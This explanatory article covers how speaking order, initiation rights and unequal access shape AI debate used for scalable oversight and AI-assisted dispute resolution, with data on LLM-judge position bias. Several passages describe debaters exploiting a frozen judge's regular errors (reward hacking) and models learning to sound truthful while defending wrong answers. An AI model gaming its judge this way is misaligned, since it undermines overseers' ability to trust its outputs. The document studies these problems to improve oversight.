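# How turn order, the right to initiate and unequal access affect AI-mediated disputes and AI oversight

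## The settings, and four kinds of procedural advantage

A party's procedural position in a dispute is what the procedure gives it: its turn to speak, its right to start or to reply, and its access to the person or machine that will decide. Two parties with equally good cases can hold unequal positions if, for example, one speaks last or knows more about how the judge tends to rule. Such inequalities arise in two settings where AI models now take part in judging: the oversight of other AI models and online dispute resolution.

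In AI oversight, the parties are models. Developers train a model partly by rewarding answers that people approve of, but approval is a poor guide when people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call the problem of supervising systems more intelligent than humans *scalable oversight*. Proposed solutions often have the supervised models argue in front of a weaker judge, either a person or a large language model (LLM) smaller than the ones arguing.

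In online dispute resolution, the parties are people or firms, and a platform guides them towards a settlement or helps decide between them. The *decision system* is the person, model or platform that settles the matter, together with the software around it.

### How an AI debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a training method and set it out as a game in five steps:

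1. Two agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to have thought of passports beforehand, because each agent has a reason to raise whatever damages the other's answer.

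The proposal depends on the premise that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the premise holds, honesty should win more often than deceit during training. Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical claim, which may be true for some judges and questions and false for others. The premise also depends on the honest side speaking after the lie. A lie in the closing statement goes unrefuted, and Irving and colleagues warned that their game might favour either the first or the second player.

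A little notation shows why the order matters. Let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) be the verdict on question *q* after Alice's statement *x* and Bob's reply *y*, where 1 means that Alice wins. Alice can force a win if

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, if some statement of hers survives every reply Bob could make. If Bob had to speak first, Alice would need only

∀*y* ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

a suitable answer to each thing Bob might say. That condition is easier to meet, since Alice can fit her statement to his.

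In the original version of the game, the agents choose their answers and may even choose the same one, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. Many later studies assign the sides instead. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave each debater one of two opposing answers, ran three rounds by default and then showed the transcript to an LLM judge. They ran both simultaneous and sequential debates. In a *simultaneous* debate, both sides write each round having seen only the earlier rounds. In a *sequential* debate, the second speaker also sees what the first has just written in that round. Some protocols mix the two. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had human debaters write their opening statements at the same time, then the judge, debater A and debater B took turns until the judge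 chose to stop.

The same study by Michael and colleagues introduced the usual baseline, *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and no opponent replies. The judge questions the adviser and then decides. Michael and colleagues assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time and doubled the adviser's length limit, so that the judge had as much text to read per round as in a debate. They meant it as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, where a model that cannot be checked may learn only to sound truthful. Kenton and colleagues also studied a milder form, *open consultancy*, in which the adviser argues for whichever answer it believes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use of a chatbot is much the same, because one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

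### What an LLM judge does with its verdict

An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to read one or more texts and return a score or a winner. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. The judge can score a single answer (say, from 1 to 10), pick the better of two answers, or grade an answer against a reference solution. Order becomes a factor when the judge compares two answers, because a model reads text in sequence and one answer has to come first.

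A verdict can end the matter or become a reward. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, a training algorithm uses an LLM judge's scores to adjust another model, so that the behaviour the judge favours becomes more frequent. If the judge compares pairs of outputs, the reward can be a win rate. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares each candidate output with the others in its group and rewards it according to its average win rate.

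In debate, the two players' rewards depend on each other. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one player, Alice, writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and another, Bob, writes a critique of it. Alice is the *proposer*, the party that puts forward an answer or claim, and Bob is the *critic*, the party that argues against it. A weaker LLM judge votes on each exchange eight times. Alice's reward is *r*, her share of the votes, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If Alice gets six of the eight votes, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

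Their judge was frozen, meaning that training changed the players but not the judge. The players could therefore learn to exploit any regular mistake in its verdicts, which researchers call *reward hacking*. A procedural advantage has a larger effect in training than in a single dispute. If a judge leans towards whoever speaks last, one party loses one case, but a training run repeats the error over many thousands of verdicts and builds it into the model.

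### Online dispute resolution

Resolution Systems Institute's *Online Dispute Resolution*, a guide for American courts, uses the term for a broad set of technologies that supplement or replace traditional ways of settling disputes, from chat messages to video mediation and tools that use AI to suggest settlement terms. The online marketplace eBay has run an internal system for disputes between buyers and sellers since 1999, and the institute says it handles more than 60 million a year. Courts first used these technologies for traffic citations, small claims such as debt and eviction, and family cases. Schmitz and Zeleznikow (2021) report in *Intelligent Legal Tech to Empower Self-Represented Litigants* that technology is often called a "fourth party", alongside the two disputants and the neutral person who helps them.

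Software design can set a turn order without anyone thinking of it as one. In one format the institute describes, the platform walks one parent through every issue in a parenting plan. The other parent then goes through those wishes and marks where the two agree and disagree, so the second parent reacts to a list instead of starting with a blank page as the first did.

Some platforms also help write the decision. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large private provider of dispute resolution, opened a service for two-party construction cases decided on documents alone, as it announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). According to Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration*, a claimant first files the case through the platform and the respondent responds. The AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the remaining steps.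 Both parties submit their positions, evidence and legal authority, and the software produces summaries that they can check and correct. It then analyses the key issues and drafts an award. The parties see neither the analysis nor the draft. A human arbitrator reviews both, makes any changes and issues the final award.

### One unpaid invoice

Suppose a builder refits a bathroom and sends the homeowner an $8,000 invoice. The homeowner refuses to pay because the new shower leaks. The builder blames an old pipe that was never part of the job. Each will write one statement, and an AI model will read the file and decide. The contract, the photographs and the leak stay the same in everything that follows.

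*Presentation order* is the order in which the judge reads finished texts. If two parties write their statements without seeing each other's, and the platform pastes both into one document, either statement could go first without any change to its wording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) uses the term *position bias* for a judge's tendency to favour a text because of its place. A *swap test*, which gives the judge the same pair twice with the order reversed, can reveal this bias.

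Suppose the homeowner can now read the builder's statement before writing. The homeowner can respond directly to the point about the old pipe, perhaps with a photograph of the new joint dripping, and the builder cannot answer. This changes the *speaking order*, the order in which the parties produce their arguments, and gives the homeowner the *last word*. The platform could still print the homeowner's statement at the top of the file, so the judge would read it first even though it was written last. Presentation order doesn't always match speaking order in real experiments either. In the transcripts of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, Alice's argument always appeared above Bob's, in both simultaneous and sequential debates, but Bob had read hers before writing his own only in the sequential ones.

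One party can sometimes have the advantages of speaking both first and last. If the builder may add a rebuttal after the homeowner's reply, the builder has both. The mathematics debates of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues came in two lengths. In the shorter version the critic had the last word, while in the longer one the proposer opened and closed the exchange.

The builder has been the claimant so far, but the homeowner could have filed first and asked for the cost of repairing the shower. Whoever holds the *initiation right*, the power to open a case, can choose its timing, forum and framing. A case opened by the builder would be about whether a customer failed to pay for finished work, while one opened by the homeowner would be about whether a tradesman left a bathroom leaking. Even if the platform took both statements simultaneously and tossed a coin for which to print first, the side that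 filed would still have chosen the question. Procedures can divide this power. The American Arbitration Association sends a case through its AI service only if both parties agree, and otherwise the case follows the traditional route, so a claimant cannot impose the AI forum alone.

Debaters in AI experiments rarely have anything like a right to initiate, because the researcher picks the question and usually the sides. The closest equivalent is *open debate*, used by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other must defend the opposite.

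*Access to the decision system* can differ even when filing, turns and page order are equal. The American Arbitration Association (2026) has announced a Resolution Simulator for use by a single party, built on the same reasoning and analysis as its AI Arbitrator. According to its *Resolution Simulator* page, the user uploads materials for both sides of the dispute and receives an analysis of the issues and a nonbinding simulated decision. The builder could use such a tool to write out the homeowner's likely defence, see how the argument about the old pipe fares, and redraft the statement before the homeowner knows that a case is coming. The inequality arises when only one party has used the simulator. The association does not describe it as a tool for claimants only, and mentions uses before, during and outside arbitration.

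Training can create a similar advantage, because a model that argues thousands of cases before a frozen judge gets a lot of practice with that judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a single model in both roles, with roughly half of each batch going to the proposer and half to the critic, so both roles got about equal practice. Training only the critic would have given it more practice with the judge than the proposer had.

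Game theory also uses *commitment order*, the order in which players fix their whole strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that covers every move the other side might make, so a single speech is only part of it. Suppose that before the builder has written anything, the homeowner makes a binding announcement: "Whatever you claim, I will offer $5,000 and not a dollar more." The homeowner will still speak second but has committed first, so the builder can plan around a known response. This can help or harm the homeowner, depending on the game.

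### Merit, skill and money

Swapping the two sides' places in the procedure separates all of these advantages from the other reasons people win disputes. If the builder and the homeowner trade places but each keeps the same evidence, lawyer and money, the last word and the place at the top of the file pass to the other side, while the leaking shower still counts against the builder.

Skill and money matter a great deal in practice. Schmitz and Zeleznikow describe litigants who have no lawyer to catch mistakes in their papers and who generally receive lower settlements and judgments. A platform could give such a person the same turns as a well-advised opponent without narrowing that gap. The legal principle of *equality of arms*, that each party must have a reasonable chance to present its case without substantial disadvantage against the other, may therefore require more than equal turns.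 The distinction between wealth and procedural position is also not always clear, because money can buy access, as when the builder can afford a simulator and the homeowner cannot.

Experiments with AI debaters can control some of this better than courts can. Carro and colleagues used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, on both sides of every debate, which keeps the debaters' general ability equal. Merit is harder to equalize because one of the two assigned answers is true. The best experimenters can do is put the true answer in each position equally often, so Carro and colleagues presented their debates in both orders. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues placed the correct answer at random, and they report that it always came first in the earlier, single-order debates run by Khan and colleagues. In those debates, a judge could have scored very well just by preferring the first answer.

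## The order in which an AI judge reads the two sides

An LLM judge that favours the first text it reads will sometimes pick the wrong winner, and a single verdict doesn't reveal this bias. In a dispute over a leak, the builder may win because an old pipe caused it, or because the platform put the builder's statement first. A swap test can distinguish these explanations because it changes the order of the statements but not their wording.

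*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that early tests of LLM judges mostly found a preference for the first text. Later tests, covering many more judges and tasks, found that some judges favour the first text, others favour the second, and a few show hardly any preference.

### Ten disputes, each judged twice

If the same party wins in both orders, the order made no difference to that dispute. If the judge picks the first statement both times, or the second both times, each party has won once and the order decided the case.

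*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge's behaviour with three numbers: position consistency, repetition stability and preference fairness. The invented results below are enough to calculate all three. Each row is a separate dispute between a builder and a homeowner, and the judge has to name a winner. The judge received the builder-first version of each dispute three times, and the last column shows how many of those runs gave the most common verdict.

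| Dispute | Winner, builder's statement first | Winner, homeowner's statement first | Effect of the swap | Agreement over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Builder | Builder | Same winner | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | Homeowner | Homeowner | Same winner | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | Builder | Homeowner | First statement wins twice | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | Builder | Builder | Same winner | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | Homeowner | Homeowner | Same winner | 3 of 3 |
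| 6 | Builder | Homeowner | First statement wins twice | 2 of 3 |
| 7 | Builder | Builder | Same winner | 3 of 3 |
| 8 | Homeowner | Builder | Second statement wins twice | 2 of 3 |
| 9 | Homeowner | Homeowner | Same winner | 3 of 3 |
| 10 | Builder | Homeowner | First statement wins twice | 3 of 3 |

*Position consistency* (PC) is the share of disputes in which the same party wins in both orders. Here that happens in six of ten, so

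PC = 6/10 = 0.6.

The other four disputes changed winner, but a judge that answers erratically would change some verdicts even if nobody touched the order. *Repetition stability* (RS) checks for this. If the judge receives prompt *j* a total of *n*ⱼ times, and *m*ⱼ of those runs return the most common verdict, then RS is the average of *m*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ over all prompts. Eight of the prompts in the table gave full agreement and two gave agreement in two runs out of three:

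RS = (8 × 1 + 2 × 2/3)/10 ≈ 0.93.

A judge that chose by coin toss would average 0.75 over three runs, and its position consistency would be about 0.5 even though it preferred neither position. A low consistency score is therefore weak evidence of position bias until repeated runs have ruled out noise.

*Preference fairness* (PF) gives the direction of the lean. Three disputes went to the first statement twice and one went to the second statement twice. Shi and colleagues weight each count by its share of all the reversals, which here are 3/4 and 1/4, and subtract:

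raw score = 1 × 1/4 − 3 × 3/4 = −2.

They then rescale the result to run from −1, where the first text wins every time, to 1, where the second always does. With ten disputes the most extreme raw scores are −10 and 10, so

PF = 2 × (−2 + 10)/20 − 1 = −0.2,

a mild lean towards the first statement. Where the judge may declare a tie, a tie in one order and a win for the first text in the other also counts as a lean towards the first.

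The table also shows how an average can hide individual reversals. Builders win six disputes when their statements come first and four when they come second, a net change of two, but the winner changes in four disputes. If two of those reversals had favored the side read first and two the side read second, preference fairness would have been zero and builders would have won equally often in either order, but the homeowner in dispute 3 would still have won or lost depending on which statement the judge read first.

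### Close cases and clear ones

Shi and colleagues collected over 150,000 judgments from 15 LLM judges in the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. The questions came from MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, and DevBench, which covers software development. On MT-Bench the judges compared answers from 30 models with those of one fixed opponent, Vicuna-13B, and had to pick a winner. On DevBench the fixed opponent was a human solution, and the judges could also declare a tie.

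Position consistency on MT-Bench ranged from 0.57 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so even the most consistent judges picked a different winner in nearly one pair out of five when the answers swapped order. Random variation cannot explain most of these reversals, because most judges gave stable verdicts when the same prompt was repeated. Repetition stability was generally above 0.85, and it was at least 0.95 for GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B.

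The lean depended on the task as well as the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench, with a preference fairness of 0.01, but leaned towards the second answer on DevBench, at 0.22. Claude 3 Haiku leaned towards the second answer on both, mildly on MT-Bench (0.18) and very strongly on DevBench (0.75), where its consistency fell to 0.23. A judge that passes a swap test on one type of case may therefore fail it on another.

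Shi and colleagues fitted statistical models to see which features of the judge, the answers and the task predicted the scores. Answer length had a small effect on whether the judge leaned toward the first or second answer, and the length of the question or of the whole prompt had no clear effect.

The gap in quality between the two answers had a strong influence, and Shi and colleagues estimated it from the verdicts themselves. For each candidate model, they calculated an overall win rate,

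win rate = (*W* + ½(*T* + *R*))/*n*,

where *W* is the number of pairs the candidate won in both orders, *T* the number tied in both, *R* the number in which the verdict changed with the order, and *n* the total. The quality gap is the distance between this rate and ½. A candidate that won eight pairs out of ten in both orders and had two reversals would have a win rate of 0.9 and a gap of 0.4. Position consistency was lowest for evenly matched candidates and rose as the gap widened in either direction.

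Part of that pattern follows from the formula. Each reversal counts as half a win, which moves the win rate towards ½, so the gap can't be larger than half the position consistency. A candidate with a gap of 0.4 must have a consistency of at least 0.8, whatever caused the reversals.

A comparison between judges gives some further support. At least 12 of the 15 judges agreed on the verdict for more than half of the MT-Bench items, and fewer than 2% of the items had no majority verdict. Shi and colleagues report that the hardest items had frequent disagreement, closely matched candidates and position bias in most of the judges. If the same is true of disputes, a photograph that clearly shows the cause of the leak should lead to the same verdict in either order, and the order of the pages would matter most when the two accounts are about equally convincing.

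Adding a third answer made judges less consistent. Shi and colleagues rotated three answers so that each appeared once in every position, and asked four of the judges to pick the best. GPT-4o picked the same winner in all three orders in 68% of cases, compared with 76% for pairs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 70% to 34%. Some decline is expected, because a consistent judge has to pick the same winner three times instead of twice.

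### The same debates in both orders

The answers in those tests did not refer to each other. In a debate, each side attacks the other, which might help a judge ignore the order. Carro and colleagues tested this with simultaneous debates about 100 pairs of statements on science and technology. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The judge then read the same arguments with the correct side either first or second.

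The judges already knew many of the answers, so Carro and colleagues instructed each one to hold a general belief about the topic, either correct or mistaken. The results below are for three small judges with the correct belief. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | After, correct side first | After, correct side second |
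|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% |

Debate made all three judges more accurate when the correct side came first and much less accurate when it came second. For Gemma the difference is 65.5 percentage points, so the order must have changed the verdict in at least about two thirds of the debates. A researcher who tested only one order would have concluded either that debate helps these judges or that it makes them much less accurate, depending on the order. Averaging over the two orders cancels the bias toward the first side but also hides it. For example, Qwen's average after the debate is 74.1%, which looks like a modest loss.

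The order of the two sides affected accuracy even when the judges were not instructed to start with a belief. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second, and Gemma's figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Judges that started with the mistaken belief were also more accurate when the correct side came first, though they were usually wrong in either order.

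Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, showed no clear effect. With the correct belief, it scored 90.9% when the correct side came first and 96.0% when it came second, a difference that could be due to chance. But each figure is based on about a hundred debates, so the test could have missed a small lean. In earlier work, Carro and colleagues found that judges of sequential debates leaned towards the second speaker.

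### Newer and larger judges

Capable models can still show position bias. In April 2026, Lech Mazur released a benchmark that tests 27 judges on cases designed to be close. According to *Ingest*, a set of notes on the first release, the benchmark used 193 pairs of nearly identical texts. For each pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 made the same requested edit to a short story. The judges saw each pair in both orders and chose the better version each time, without seeing the original request.

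On average, the judges picked the story they saw first 63.3% of the time. The median judge changed its choice in 44.8% of the pairs for which it named a winner in both orders. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning changed its choice in 66.3% of its pairs. Mistral Large 3 picked the second story more often than the first.

These rates are far higher than the 18% that Shi and colleagues found for GPT-4, but they do not show that judges have become worse. Shi and colleagues compared a wide range of models with a fixed opponent, so their pairs often had an obvious winner, whereas Mazur's pairs differ very little. The high rates fit the idea that order matters most in close cases. Mazur did not test people on the same stories, so it is unclear whether they would have changed their minds less often than the models.

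A judge can also avoid reversals by declaring ties. Xiaomi's MiMo model changed its choice in only 19.8% of decisive pairs, but it declared ties in 30% of its answers and named a winner in both orders for 54.9% of the pairs. According to the notes, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 were the only judges that regularly named a winner and had few reversals.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* deals with this problem by counting ties separately. When a judge may answer "equal", judging a pair in both orders can produce the same winner twice, opposite winners, two ties or only one tie. The study counts the same winner twice and two ties as consistent. It also tested four judges without the option of a tie, each on 1,200 pairs of summaries. The share of pairs in which the judge picked the same position in both orders ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B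 to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

On another set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second text. The order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of these, and whichever came first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral. The order affected its verdict on 142 pairs, and it chose the second summary both times in 68 of these and the first both times in 38.

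DeepSeek models appear at both ends of the range. Version 3.1 was the least steady of four judges on summaries, version 3.2 was among the steadiest on stories, and V4-Flash had little lean on a different set of summaries. Because the tasks differ, the results do not show that each version improved on the last. Still, a platform could change a party's chances by updating its judge, even if the procedure stayed the same.

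### One answer and a list of scores

A platform could have the AI judge score each party's statement separately instead of comparing the two side by side. The judge would use a rubric that lists the possible scores and describes what earns each one. It would read only one statement for each score, so there would be no first or second party, but the rubric would still list the scores in some order.

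In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) treated the rubric as a multiple-choice question and tested six open-weight judges. They gave each judge the same text ten times, reordering a five-point rubric so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge whose choices depended only on the descriptions would choose each position 20% of the time.

When Gemma-3-27B scored news summaries, it chose the score listed last 31.4% of the time and the score listed first 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first score more often, at 27.8%, compared with 16.8% for the last. GPT-OSS-120B chose the two almost equally often. For five of the six judges, this position bias was weakest on scales of three or five points and stronger on scales of two or nine.

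Many rubrics have the judge score several criteria at once, such as coherence and relevance. Xu and colleagues found that the order of these criteria also changed the scores in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion they tested. In the most extreme case, moving a criterion within the list shifted its average score by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

Such shifts can change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each question twice, once using scores from the rubric in its usual order and once using scores averaged over the rearranged versions. The top answer differed for 15% to 41% of questions, depending on the judge and the question set. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no lean on average, changed its top answer for 21% to 38% of questions. When the answers are close, small shifts in individual scores are enough to change which one ranks first.

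The advantage here belongs to whoever writes the rubric, who could affect the outcome through a choice that looks like mere layout. The builder and the homeowner would face the same rubric, so neither gains an advantage from their place in the file.

### Causes inside the model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and combines information from different tokens through an operation called attention. Most language models use *causal attention*, which lets the model draw only on the current token and the ones before it. If the builder's statement comes first, the model processes it without access to the homeowner's statement, then processes the homeowner's statement and everything after it with access to the builder's.

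This asymmetry could make a judge favour the first text. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* cites a 2025 finding by Wu and colleagues that causal attention favours earlier positions. The results for the three small judges in Carro and colleagues' debates fit this explanation, but Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second summary, so something else must be able to outweigh the effect.

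*Position encoding* is one possible cause of order effects. Attention needs information about token order, so designers encode each token's position or its distance from other tokens. Some of these schemes weaken the connection between tokens as the distance between them grows. The judge writes its verdict after reading both texts, so the second text is closer to the verdict and might have more influence on it.

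The same study also cites Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that models made best use of information at the beginning and end of a long input. Causal attention and position encoding could together produce this result, but so could patterns learned from training text, where openings and endings often contain the main points. A swap test cannot separate these explanations because reversing two texts changes both which one can attend to the other and how far each is from the verdict. A researcher would have to alter one mechanism inside the model without changing the other. Shi and colleagues point out that remedies requiring such internal changes are impractical for closed models.

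A judge may also have a *label preference*, a tendency to answer "A" or "1" regardless of the text it labels. In the usual swap test the first text is always "A", so a preference for the letter looks the same as a preference for the first position. In the debates of Carro and colleagues, judges had to answer "Statement 1" or "Statement 2", but the paper does not specify whether the statements swapped labels when the arguments swapped order. A preference for "Statement 1" could explain some of the difference between the two orders only if they did.

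Rubrics allow a cleaner test, because a score keeps its number when it moves to another place in the list. Xu and colleagues modelled the attraction of each option as a sum,

attraction = content + score + place,

in which "content" is how well the description fits the text, "score" is a general preference for giving that number, and "place" is a preference for that position in the list. Place had a significant effect in 23 of the 24 combinations of judge and dataset. A preference for place therefore exists alongside any preference for particular numbers, at least when models choose from a rubric.

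Rewriting the rubric from a list into continuous prose made the position effect about a fifth stronger, so the list format was not the cause. An instruction to ignore the order made almost no difference, but adding worked reference points for both ends of the scale reduced the effect by about a third. More reasoning did not reliably reduce it. When Xu and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to medium on one dataset of stories, the effect fell sharply, but it rose slightly at the highest setting.

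A model's fixed design cannot by itself explain whether it favours the first or second answer. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Gemini 1.0 Pro clearly favoured the second answer on MT-Bench, with a preference fairness score of 0.30, and very slightly favoured the first on DevBench, with a score of −0.05. The two tests differed in their questions, their answers and whether the judge could declare a tie.

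## Speaking last in a debate

A later turn, unlike an argument's position on the page, also affects what a debater can write. The second speaker in a sequential debate gets an extra chance to attack and a final argument that the opponent cannot answer.

### Three rounds, argument by argument

Suppose Alice and Bob debate for three rounds. Alice makes arguments A1, A2 and A3, and Bob makes B1, B2 and B3. The table lists the opposing arguments each debater has seen before writing each of their own.

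| Argument | Sequential debate, Alice first | Simultaneous debate |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | none | none |
| B1 | A1 | none |
| A2 | B1 | B1 |
| B2 | A1, A2 | A1 |
| A3 | B1, B2 | B1, B2 |
| B3 | A1, A2, A3 | A1, A2 |

Alice has the same material to respond to in both formats and can attack in two of her three turns. Bob can attack in two turns of the simultaneous debate and in all three turns of the sequential one. In the simultaneous debate, neither debater can answer the other's final argument (A3 or B3). In the sequential debate, Bob can answer A3, but Alice still cannot answer B3.

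In a debate of *N* rounds, Bob can attack *N* times and Alice *N* − 1 times. Bob's extra attack therefore matters less as debates get longer, but Alice can never answer his final argument.

A different turn order can separate the two advantages. If Alice speaks, Bob replies and Alice rebuts, each side can attack once, but Alice has the last word. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that adding this rebuttal during training helped when the judge was weak.

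### The last-mover advantage in a simple model

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, worked out what the second speaker gains in a simplified game they call feature debate:

1. The world is a long list of facts, or features, each with a value between 0 and 1. Both debaters know all of them. The judge knows only how likely each possible world is.
2. The question has a true answer between 0 and 1. The debaters choose their answers, *a*₁ and *a*₂, at the same time.
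3. A coin toss decides who argues first. The debaters then take turns revealing one feature each, until each has revealed *N*.
4. The judge updates its estimate of the answer after each revelation and finishes with an estimate *e*.
5. Debater 1 receives |*e* − *a*₂| − |*e* − *a*₁|, and debater 2 receives the negative of that amount. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate wins.

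The debater with the higher answer tries to raise the estimate, and the other tries to lower it. If both play as well as possible, the final estimate is *H* when the debater raising it speaks second, and *L* when the debater lowering it speaks second. *L* is never higher than *H*, because the second speaker can adapt to what the first has revealed. Kovařík and Carey show that a debater's best answers are those between *L* and *H*.

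The second speaker's gain then follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose both answers lie in this range and the second speaker has the higher one, *b*, while the first speaker has *a*. The estimate ends at *H*, which is at least as high as both answers, so the second speaker receives

(*H* − *a*) − (*H* − *b*) = *b* − *a*.

If the second speaker has the lower answer, the estimate ends at *L* and the second speaker again gains the distance between the answers. The second speaker therefore always gains |*a*₁ − *a*₂|, and the first speaker loses the same amount. The coin toss gives both debaters the same expected payoff, but once they have chosen different answers from this range, it decides who wins.

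### Two switches and a hallway light

A small example shows where this advantage comes from. Two switches control a hallway light, which is on when exactly one of them is up. The judge has to estimate the probability that the light is on, and believes that each switch has a 10% chance of being up, independently of the other. The judge's starting estimate is therefore

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Both switches are up, so the light is off and the true answer is 0. Alice answers 0.8 and Bob answers 0.3. Each may reveal one fact, either the position of a switch or something irrelevant, such as the colour of the carpet.

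If Alice speaks second, she makes sure the judge learns about exactly one switch. If Bob reveals a switch, she talks about the carpet, and if Bob talks about the carpet, she reveals a switch. The judge knows one switch is up and thinks the other is probably down, so the judge's estimate ends at 0.9. Alice's answer is 0.1 away and Bob's is 0.6 away, so Alice gains 0.5.

If Bob speaks second, he can prevent this. If Alice reveals one switch, he reveals the other and the estimate falls to 0. If she mentions something irrelevant, he does too, and the estimate stays at 0.18. Bob gains 0.5 either way. The winner depends entirely on who speaks second, even though neither debater changes their answer or says anything false.

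Here *L* is 0.18 and *H* is 0.9, a gap of 0.72. This gap limits how accurate the debate can be. Every answer between *L* and *H* is equally good for the debaters, so the winning answer could be at either end of the range. The truth can't be close to both ends. The best case is a truth exactly halfway between them, and even then the winning answer could be wrong by

(*H* − *L*)/2 = 0.36.

In the hallway, the truth lies outside the range, so the error could be as large as 0.9. Honesty doesn't help here either. If Alice gave the true answer, 0, and Bob answered 0.5, she would gain 0.14 if she spoke second but lose 0.5 if she spoke first.

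Kovařík and Carey draw from this relationship the practical rule that if reversing the speaking order changes the debaters' payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. To apply the rule, a researcher has to run the debate again with the other side opening. Kovařík and Carey are less worried about unfairness between the debaters, since designers can randomise the order or have both sides speak at once.

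A debate can have a small order effect and still be inaccurate. Suppose the true answer is 1 if *N* + 1 features all have the value 1, and 0 otherwise. All of them do have the value 1, but the judge considers this so unlikely that only seeing every feature would be convincing. The debater arguing for 1 can reveal only *N* features, and the opponent will not reveal the missing one. The judge's estimate ends at 0 whoever speaks first, so there is no last-mover advantage, but the error is as large as possible.

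The advantage of speaking last disappears in two cases. The first is when the debate is long enough for either side to reveal everything relevant. With two turns each, either Alice or Bob alone could reveal both switches, and the estimate would end at 0 in either order. The second is when each argument counts for the same amount regardless of what else the judge has heard, as in a list of a car's pros and cons. Each debater then presents their strongest *N* arguments, and the total is the same in any order.

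The hallway is different because the second switch reverses the meaning of the first. Speaking last helps most in cases like this, where a late fact can overturn an earlier one. In the dispute over the leaking shower, for example, a plumber's report might support the homeowner until the builder shows that the plumber inspected a different bathroom.

The model rests on strong assumptions. Both debaters know everything and play perfectly, and they never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly, but treats the revealed facts as if nobody had selected them. A judge who considered why a debater chose to reveal a particular fact might do better. The judge also doesn't favour what it heard most recently, so the second speaker's whole advantage comes from being free to choose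 which facts to reveal. Real judges may have other biases, and Kovařík and Carey note that some could favour the first speaker.

### Moral questions with no correct answer

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested speaking order with language models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions, and kept the 145 on which the models took the same stance when the wording changed. In one dilemma, a scientist realises that the military will probably use an invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it.

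The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. Each of the six possible pairs debated every scenario twice, with a different model opening each time, which produced 290 sequential debates per pair.

If order made no difference, the second debater should win about 145 of the 290 debates, even when one model is much more persuasive, because each model speaks second equally often. The second debater would win 160 or more debates by chance alone less than 5% of the time. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won far more than half.

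The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most lopsided pairing, in which o3 won 76% of the debates. A large difference in skill may leave few debates close enough for speaking order to decide the winner.

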